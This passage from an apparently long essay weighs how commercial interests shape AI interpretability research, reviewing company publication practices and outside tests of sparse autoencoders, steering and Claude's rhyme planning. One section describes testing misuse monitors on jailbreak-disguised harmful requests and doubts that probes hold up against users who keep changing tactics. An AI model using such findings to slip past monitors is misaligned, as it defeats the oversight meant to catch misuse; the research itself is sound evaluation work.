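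Investors also prefer good news. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Employees' shares now have a public price that bad news about Claude could lower. But a paper about a few features is unlikely to move the share price of such a large company. A researcher's hopes of promotion, or a manager's opinion of the project, may matter more from day to day. Being publicly traded also makes it easier for investors to sue over misleading statements, which could lead a company to make more accurate statements or simply to say less.

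Striking results help with recruitment. Amodei advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, urges academics and neuroscientists to enter the field, and writes that recent results make him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He also publicly sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which gives the company a reason to show progress.

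When he discusses regulation, however, Amodei stresses how immature the tools are. He argues that governments shouldn't yet require companies to scan their models, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He prefers a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. A company with a large interpretability team would look good under that rule. The two positions are compatible, since a field can be promising and immature at once. But his case against mandatory scans would be weaker if the tools were shown to work well already, and he would have a harder time attracting recruits if they were shown not to work.

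Even alarming results can be useful to a developer. Amodei complains that it is hard to rally support for dealing with the risks of models deceiving people or seeking power without solid evidence of this happening in the real world. If Anthropic found such evidence inside Claude, it might lose customers but win a policy argument. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). The dispute concerned Amodei's warnings about jobs, and the accusation doesn't show that Anthropic distorted a result. But people who distrust the company disagree about the direction of its bias, since Casper suspected it of making models look safer than they are and Sacks suspected it of exaggerating the danger.

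A company's interest in accuracy is easiest to see when it tests its own tools. Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. A tool that produced attractive but false explanations would be useless for this, and relying on it could let a serious fault reach customers.

But a company can want the truth for itself without wanting to publish it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman, Cailin O'Connor, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, gives the example of the oil company Exxon, whose researchers predicted global warming with remarkable accuracy in the late 1970s. Exxon chose not to disclose those predictions. A company's interest in accuracy makes its private knowledge more reliable, but readers see only what it releases.

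### Choosing the question

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that most of the ways companies influence research don't involve fraud. For example, a company can support sound research on a question that draws attention away from its product. Fossil-fuel companies sponsored work on people's carbon footprints, and Facebook argued in a study it produced that its users were more responsible for political polarisation than its algorithm. Such findings can be true and still mislead if few people study the product itself.

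A company might publish many interpretability studies of how its model writes poetry or adds numbers, but few of why it gave someone dangerous advice. It might also keep studying which concepts a method can find, while rarely testing whether a method that takes fewer resources would work as well. Casper made this complaint about Anthropic.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) provides some evidence about the influence of company money, based on nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers acknowledging no funding. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than other papers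 did.

The study is weak evidence about interpretability in particular. Its data end in 2022, before most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It counts funding acknowledgements, so it can miss papers by company employees whose only funding is their salary. It also leaves out papers that companies publish only on their own websites. Industry-funded papers may get more citations because companies can afford larger experiments, or because the papers are better. The figures show that company money supports a small and unusually visible share of conference research, but they don't show that it determines what other researchers study.

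Access to models may influence researchers' choice of questions more than grants do. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that the centre of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, which have better access to data, computing power and engineers. Academics who can't inspect the largest models have to study smaller ones or ask a company for help.

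In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that they and much of the field had put a lot of energy into sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done much to popularise the method. But academics also had scientific reasons to try it, and the companies' influence is hard to separate from an enthusiasm that many researchers shared.

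### Choosing the test

Researchers who have settled on a question can still choose a test that favours the answer they want. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards of proof in several studies involving Meta, which owns Facebook. When Meta's own researchers measured benefits to well-being, they accepted p-values below 0.1. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. When Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 US election, they used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook, with a p-value of 0.015. After correction the figure was 0.076, so they treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used for the benefits.

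Using the lenient standard for good news and the strict one for bad news creates bias, even though either standard can be reasonable and correcting for many outcomes is good practice. An interpretability team could introduce the same bias by requiring much stronger evidence to say that a feature represents deception than to say that one represents honesty.

The choice of score matters too. Researchers often judge an SAE by having another model label its features, testing how well each label predicts when the feature is active, and averaging the results. To show how this average can mislead, Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few features that nobody can interpret represent everything else. The many word-pair features would make the average score excellent, but the features active on an ordinary sentence would mostly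 be the uninterpretable ones. They recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often.

A company could report only the simple average because it gives a flattering number, but a university team could do the same out of custom, so it is hard to detect a commercial motive from one paper. A reader would need to see the company switch measures when the usual one gave an unwelcome result, but companies can try out measures in private. Preregistration doesn't entirely solve this problem because, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, a company can analyse its data first and then register a study it already expects to succeed. Academics can do the same with an open-weight model.

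### Results that stay inside the company

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), says that the new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three outlets relied on the *Financial Times* report, so they don't independently confirm it.

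The report describes more than one kind of secrecy, and each should affect readers differently. If a company hides its models' failures, its published record will look too good. If it hides its best techniques from competitors, the unpublished results may be better than the published ones, and readers who assume they are unfavorable will be wrong. Google may have held back research on OpenAI's weaknesses to avoid a quarrel, since a wish to look good wouldn't explain that decision.

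The clearest allegation that a company suppressed unwelcome findings concerns economics. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to *WIRED*'s sources. Some of them said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the company's chief economist reports to its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for political damage control.

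OpenAI denied suppressing research. eWeek quotes its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, who said that the company had expanded its economic research and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. It also quotes an internal message in which chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it was also expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. Kwon's message could mean publishing bad news alongside a remedy, or delaying bad news until there is one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a milder version of the complaint when he left in October 2024, writing that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output that it had become hard to publish on every topic that seemed important.

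Contracts can discourage former employees from revealing what a company withheld. In November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Google DeepMind staff were petitioning against a clause that forbids them to criticise the company, even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes Google's reply that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and doesn't plan to enforce the clause against people who have left. Google had begun removing the clause from new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones. One anonymous employee thought that an unenforceable clause could only be meant to intimidate people. While such clauses remain, former employees' silence is weak evidence that a company has hidden nothing.

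A company can also avoid unwelcome results by not doing the research that might produce them. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual-reality headsets. The employees also said that Meta had deleted evidence, and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. An AI company could similarly decide not to check a model for signs of deception before releasing it.

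These accounts are evidence that AI companies sometimes restrict publication for commercial reasons, which should make readers think selective publication more likely, although none of them describes a suppressed interpretability paper. The OpenAI case is most relevant to interpretability research that could embarrass the company, such as an investigation of why a product harmed someone, and much less relevant to a study of how a small model does arithmetic.

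### What comes out, and who gets access

Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Facebook acted during a 2020 surge in hate speech that later subsided on all platforms, so almost anything it tried might have seemed to work. They also know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, although the company presumably tried some.

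Interpretability teams now investigate real incidents in which models misbehaved, and selective publication could be a problem here too. Suppose a team investigates ten incidents, finds a convincing explanation for three and publishes those three. Even if each report is accurate, readers would overestimate how often the method works. Publishing the number of investigations the team started would be enough to prevent this.

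Company teams do publish some failures. An update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team included replications and negative results that didn't meet its standard for a full paper. In its June 2026 bulletin, Anthropic's team disclosed a weakness in its new kind of SAE. But both teams reported these failures in informal updates meant mainly for specialists, so the public is more likely to hear about the successes.

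Companies also decide which outsiders can work with their data. Meta chose two academics with existing ties to the company to lead the outside team in its 2020 election research, and every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The project's independent observer called this arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers didn't disclose when they first published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare introducing these measures to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

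An AI company could give a friendly university team access to only selected layers of a closed model, or to features its staff had already extracted. The academics might do excellent work without being able to tell what was missing. In a Meta project, outside researchers published several papers before anyone discovered that their data lacked nearly half of the users whose politics were known. There was no sign that Meta had done this deliberately, but nobody outside the company could check the data against another source.

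Collaboration with AI companies can produce unflattering results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. Two of the paper's authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, belong to the Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in SAEs.

### From the paper to the public message

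A company can report an experiment accurately and then describe it more favorably to the public. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That is roughly the size of the largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but only about 12 million of that SAE's features were ever active in the researchers' sample of text. Some of the others may respond to rare text, but saying that the researchers had found them all is generous.

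Amodei acknowledges that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, that researchers have traced only a few circuits, and that a gap remains between theory and practical use. The first two limitations are reasons to do more of the same work. The inactive features are a less convenient limitation, because much of a larger SAE might be inactive too.

Templeton and colleagues were more careful than their chief executive, and disclosed the inactive features and other limits of their work. Such disclosures should raise readers' confidence in the paper, because they make the results easier to challenge. But they do the company little harm if most people read only the public summary. In company-funded drug studies, the conclusions seemed to need discounting more than the data did. Readers should similarly discount a chief executive's account of a paper more than the measurements in it.

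### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The best evidence against a simple account of company bias is a 2025 post by Smith and colleagues, who had released a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) called Gemma Scope for other researchers to use. Because there is no gold standard for judging SAEs, they chose a practical task and tested whether SAEs could compete with a simpler method.

The task was to detect when a user was asking a model for something harmful. To make it harder, the researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They also put some alarming text in harmless requests, such as asking the model only to count the words. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The model was Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight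 model from Google.

The simpler method, a linear probe, multiplies every number in the model's activity at one layer by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. A high total means the request is probably harmful. The SAE detectors used the activity of one feature or a small group of features. Smith and colleagues expected them to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

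The opposite happened. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data properly. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

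Smith and colleagues then trained their SAEs further on the model's own conversations, which the original training had not included, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the model's activity. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activity, which suggests that the SAEs lost relevant information.

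SAEs did help the team find one flaw in its training data. Using an SAE feature that responded to question marks, the team discovered that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for punctuation. The team corrected this, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws.

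Smith and colleagues decided to give research on SAEs a lower priority. They said their own results were disheartening but would not have justified the change on their own, and they also pointed to other teams' disappointing results on steering models and making them forget information. They still thought SAEs could be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Smith and colleagues also discuss a study by Anthropic researchers that found SAEs slightly better than a simple probe at detecting misuse of biology. Anthropic is closely associated with SAEs, which might make a reader suspicious of this result, but Smith and colleagues offer an innocent explanation. The Anthropic team combined SAE activity from the whole prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread across it, whereas in Gemma the evidence about harmful intent seemed to be concentrated near the end of the user's message. They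 also suspected that a better version of the probe would have removed the advantage.

### When bad news is convenient

Smith and colleagues had built and promoted SAEs, so their negative result went against their own interests. It did much less harm to Google's commercial interests. It exposed no danger in a Google product, and it suggested that a method needing very little compute could monitor models for misuse. The result also supported the team's move to more practical research, which they later defended in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

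A team that wants to abandon a method has a reason to find that the method fails, and could choose its evidence accordingly. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs beat simple probes at this general kind of task, and that a single comparison has a 20% chance of going against SAEs if they are better and an 80% chance if they aren't. One comparison that goes against SAEs should lower the reader's belief to 20%. But if the team tried three tasks and reported only that SAEs had lost at least one comparison, the reader's belief should fall only to 33%. Unreported attempts can therefore weaken the evidence from a negative result, just as they can for a positive one.

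Smith and colleagues' account makes this kind of selection less likely. They picked a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage, and they worked to improve the SAEs after the first results were disappointing. Researchers looking for an excuse to stop working on SAEs would have had little reason to do either. But readers have only the team's word for what it expected. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper supports the team's conclusion across many more datasets, but it isn't fully independent because the two teams overlap.

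The open materials are a stronger reason to believe the result. Anyone can download Gemma and the original SAEs, train a linear probe and repeat most of the comparison, though one of the test datasets was internal to Google. Readers who can do that don't need to judge the team's motives for publishing.

Smith and colleagues also make a claim based on the same experiment that suits Google. They expect that linear probes could cheaply monitor today's most advanced models. The probes' nearly perfect score supports that claim for one small model and one collection of prompts. It doesn't establish that a probe would work as well on a much larger model, with users who keep changing tactics to avoid detection. A reader could reasonably accept the finding about SAEs on Gemma with almost no discount and still want outside evidence before relying on the probes to keep a commercial model safe.

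## Outside tests of features and steering

Outsiders can repeat Google DeepMind's tests on Gemma, but not Anthropic's best-known result, the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They have instead tried the same method, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on smaller open-weight models and compared it with simpler methods and random baselines.

These tests found real faults. A fault can be a false measurement, a conclusion broader than the evidence supports, a missing control (a comparison that shows what would have happened anyway), or a method that is less useful than its supporters hoped. Some of these faults are better evidence of commercial bias than others.

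### What Anthropic claimed

Templeton and colleagues' main claims in May 2024 were that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models and that researchers can use those features to steer the models.

In "Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's researchers checked that a concept was present in the text whenever its feature was strongly active. They had more trouble checking whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in every example.

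They also checked whether the SAE's features merely duplicated Claude's neurons. They searched earlier layers for the neuron that best matched each feature in a random sample from their smallest SAE. For 82% of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less, where 1 would be a perfect match.

For the second claim, they steered with hand-picked features. When they strengthened a feature for transport infrastructure, Claude changed its advice on the best way to a nearby grocery store from walking to walking across the bridge. Strengthening a feature for coding errors made Claude report an error in a correct program. The team called steering "remarkably effective", but warned that one of the coding results depended on the details of the prompt.

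The team presented its showcase features only as proof that interpretable features exist, and one good example is enough for that. Showing that most labels are accurate, or that steering usually works, would require a representative sample.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how far the two claims extend. They work at the Munich School of Philosophy and the California Institute of Technology. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had written the feature labels.

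They reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly as test sentences became more relevant to coffee. When they gave the model the words "My favorite drink is", it continued with margaritas and mojitos. When they strengthened the feature, it continued with coffee. Features for sadness and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

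They then looked for failures and found them easily. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

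Similar labels also did not reliably show how features differed. Layer 18 had five features labeled as representing coffee or coffee culture. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and compared the features' rescaled responses. If the labels were precise, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own terms than the other four did, but only two of the five met this test.

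Steering could also be erratic. The unsteered model's output gave baseball as its favourite sport. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at double that strength. Strengthening a feature about coffee and health produced coffee as the favourite drink at one strength and tea at a slightly higher one.

These examples don't show how often the method fails. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative study, and argue that even a few easily found faults matter if people want to rely on the method for safety. That is reasonable for safety-critical uses, but hand-picked failures are no more representative than hand-picked successes. They also sampled the model's answers with a single random seed, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be partly due to chance.

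Their SAEs were also much smaller than Anthropic's, with 32,768 features each, about a thousandth of the number in Anthropic's largest. A small SAE may have to use one feature for several things that a larger one would separate. In Anthropic's study, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became eleven narrower features in the largest. The coffin feature also came from near the end of the model, whereas Anthropic studied only the middle layer. This difference in layer can't explain the result for the Morocco feature, which came from layer 18.

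Some of the fragility may come from Llama Scope's SAEs rather than from the method in general. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got good steering results from Google's SAEs on a Gemma model, but couldn't steer a version of Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope.

The successful examples make the bridge result more believable, because people with no stake in Anthropic got the same kind of effect from a different model. The failures undermine the more general conclusion that a feature's label can be trusted without testing that feature, but they don't suggest that Anthropic's measurements were false.

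### Autoencoders with random parts

A more basic doubt is whether a high interpretability score shows that an SAE has learned anything about the model. These scores measure how well labels predict when features are active, and Anthropic used one to compare features with neurons.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was deliberately restricted. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each feature and uses those directions to rebuild the model's activity. In one restricted version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the encoder was random and fixed. In a third, the decoder's directions started out random and could move only a limited distance during training.

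The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. The third version had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. It also did about as well as the trained SAE when the researchers edited facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

If a half-random SAE scores 0.88, a score of 0.90 is very weak evidence that training found the right directions. Its likelihood ratio, as used in the earlier calculations, is close to 1.

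But the third version was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At that limit, 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training. The versions with a completely random half usually did worse. On the fact-editing test, the one with random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 at most settings, while fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Even in these versions, training could adjust the other half of the SAE, and Gemma was fully trained.

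Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, so they could count how many an SAE found. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% and the other three found almost none.

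The SAEs in the bridge study could therefore explain at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activity, as reported, and still miss most of Claude's features. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's design was not among the four and the artificial features, unlike real ones, were independent of one another. But the bridge study found a similar pattern, in which its SAEs usually had features for chemical elements common in the training data and lacked features for rare ones.

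Anthropic compared features with neurons and showed that features are easier to label. The missing control is a comparison with random or half-random SAEs, which is needed to show how much of that advantage comes from learning. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They declared no competing interests, but they had published their own SAE design in 2025. That gave them a reason to want SAEs to look good, so it is no reason to doubt their criticism.

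### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested so many places that some matched the photographs by chance, and that analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It collects cases in which a method produced a plausible explanation of a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. In one 2025 study, for example, Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable SAE features in untrained language models.

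The paper's own experiments use probes instead of SAEs. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of BERT, an early language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. The probe on the real model easily beat guessing in every layer, but its performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of the probes on the random copies in any layer. This can happen because even a random network responds differently to different words, and a probe can learn which responses go with words like "terrible".

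Some results partly survive the control. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activity as it read their names. The model's initial representations of the words, which are lists of numbers, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers passed these lists through layers with random parameters, the figure fell to 38% by the last layer. The trained model's last layers predicted location clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

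*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that several explanations may fit the same evidence, a problem that a random control can't solve. For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and output 1 if either node is 1. One researcher switches off B, finds that A alone reproduces every output, and reports A as the mechanism. Another switches off A and reports B. Both explanations are incomplete, even though the experiments are sound. To discover this, someone has to force A to 1 when the input is 0. The output is then 1, but it would be 0 if B were the whole mechanism.

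In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose a second route to the same behaviour. A company and a university could therefore publish incompatible circuits for that behaviour without either being biased. Calling either circuit the only mechanism would be an overstatement, one that Joshi and colleagues also criticised in research on refusals.

Many of the missing controls take little compute. Researchers don't have to retrain the model, and 20 random versions of it are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level if the real model beats them all. Readers can reasonably expect these controls from both companies and universities, but for a closed model like Claude, only the company can run them.

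### Steering against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs against many other methods on two open-weight Gemma models, the kind of comparison Casper had asked for. Most of the researchers were at Stanford, including Potts, who had defended interpretability against sceptics.

They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from the published labels of Google's SAE features. For most methods, they also generated 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed it. In the detection test, each method had to recognise the concept in new text. In the steering test, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any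 rating is zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
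| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the model's average activity on texts that express the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks. For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked much better than either method.

The detection scores suggest that bad labels were a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best SAE feature for each concept, instead of relying on published labels, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap with difference in means. But a method that just counted words scored only slightly lower, at 0.914, and choosing features that were better detectors did not improve steering.

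Unlike Anthropic's bridge demonstration, the test requires a steered model to follow instructions as well as express the concept. In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a "China" feature and asked the model what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave it full marks for the concept but zero for following the instruction, so the overall score was zero. Claude would probably have failed in the same way if it had answered every question by describing itself as a bridge. The bridge experiment is good evidence that a feature affects behaviour, but weak evidence about whether steering with it is useful.

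In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, partly reversed the verdict on SAEs. They suspected that the published labels were to blame and replaced them with tags people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured how much of each post it was active on and picked the tag that this measure predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

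At several of the sites in the larger Gemma model, features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, and SAEs below 0.2. The improvement also appeared in a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop their procedure. As a check, they steered with 100 random features under the old labels and scored close to the original low result. Better selection and labelling therefore seem to explain much of the improvement.

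The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which used different concepts and layers, and did not rerun it on theirs. Their tags were simpler than the old labels, and prompting did better with them, so LoRA might have too. They say the earlier study used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches, their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a typical one does.

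Even with the new labels, SAEs did worse than prompting. The paper's full title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", which is fair for difference in means but not for prompting, the simplest baseline. The two studies are compatible, because SAE features with the usual automatic labels steer badly and a carefully selected minority steer much better. Both are consistent with Anthropic's claim that features can steer a model. There is less support, here and in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests, for the hope that SAEs would be a better practical tool than simpler methods.

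### Which faults point to a conflict of interest

None of these tests found a false measurement in the bridge study, but the researchers had no access to Claude's internals and so could not check the study's measurements. If Anthropic had misreported a grade or a percentage, an experiment on Llama or Gemma would be very unlikely to expose it. The replication does make it more plausible that the reported effects are real.

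Commercial interest would lead a company to draw conclusions that are too general, since these make its method look more powerful, but an inventor's pride would have the same effect. An early paper on SAEs by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2023), who then worked outside the large AI companies, used the same kind of interpretability score and had "highly interpretable features" in its title. Jørgensen and Hansen, who work at a university, gave their paper a title that overstates what their comparison with prompting supports. Overstatement by a company is therefore weak evidence of commercial bias.

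Missing controls are even weaker evidence that a conflict of interest biased the research. Neuroscientists with no commercial interest in brain scanners also used methods that appeared to find emotions in a dead fish. Korznikov and colleagues criticised standard tests used by researchers in both universities and companies, and people who use the same test tend to miss the same problems. A conflict of interest could make a company slower to look for a control that might spoil a good result, but showing this would require evidence that the company had considered the control and avoided it.

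It is also common for methods to prove less useful than hoped. In *AxBench*, four other ways of finding a steering direction, including the linear probe, scored lower than SAEs. Unusually poor results for SAEs compared with methods from universities would have been some evidence that Anthropic's position had protected a poor idea. In both steering studies, the researchers' own method did well, as an inventor's interest would predict. Wu and colleagues' method came first among those that steer through internal activity, and Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure rescued SAEs' performance. Each team may simply have had a good idea, but readers have the same reason to want outside tests of these methods as they had with Anthropic's.

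Anthropic itself published several of the weaknesses that outsiders later found. Hiding them would have been better evidence of commercial bias. The company disclosed limits in the bridge study and released a 2024 study of 29 features by Durmus and colleagues. Ronge and colleagues note that the 2024 study treated automatic labels only as hypotheses and found that a feature related to discrimination might not change discrimination in the direction its label suggested. They also cite the bridge study's footnote that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence on the output. Outsiders who read Anthropic's technical work closely could have anticipated much of the later criticism.

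This record can't rule out selective publication, because a company could disclose some weaknesses and withhold worse ones. It also can't rule out industrial selection. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the bridge study. One would expect that whether the company hired people whose methods gave promising results or people who were good at the work.

Anthropic's control over Claude has a clearer effect than any bias in its researchers. When a test on Llama goes badly, a defender of the original result can blame the smaller model or the inferior SAEs, and may be right. Anthropic could address much of this doubt by training half-random SAEs on one of its own models, steering with a random sample of features, and publishing the scores whatever they were. Until it does, the outside tests support the claim that the bridge feature exists and affects Claude's behaviour, but they give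 little reason to assume that an untested feature in Claude does what its label describes.

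## Outside tests of planning and introspection claims

Two of Anthropic's best-known findings go beyond matching features to concepts. In 2025 its researchers reported that Claude can pick a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. One of them, Jack Lindsey, reported the same year that Claude can sometimes detect when someone has tampered with its internal activity. Outsiders cannot repeat either experiment on Claude, but several teams have tried versions of them on open-weight models.

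### The carrot and the rabbit

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model writes one token at a time, so it might choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it might choose "rabbit" first and write towards it.

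The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose features stand in for part of the model's computation, and traced which features led Claude to write "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

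They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their transcoder had missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

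### The same experiment on small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Éric Jacopin of Cosmic AI in France tested the line-break result on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times their size.

Anthropic's paper had not stated how strongly its researchers steered, so Jacopin tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model and transcoder. The choice of feature could matter even more. In one case, injecting one feature made the target word 3.5 times as likely as normal, while injecting another made it nearly 34,000 times as likely, although its probability was still below 1%.

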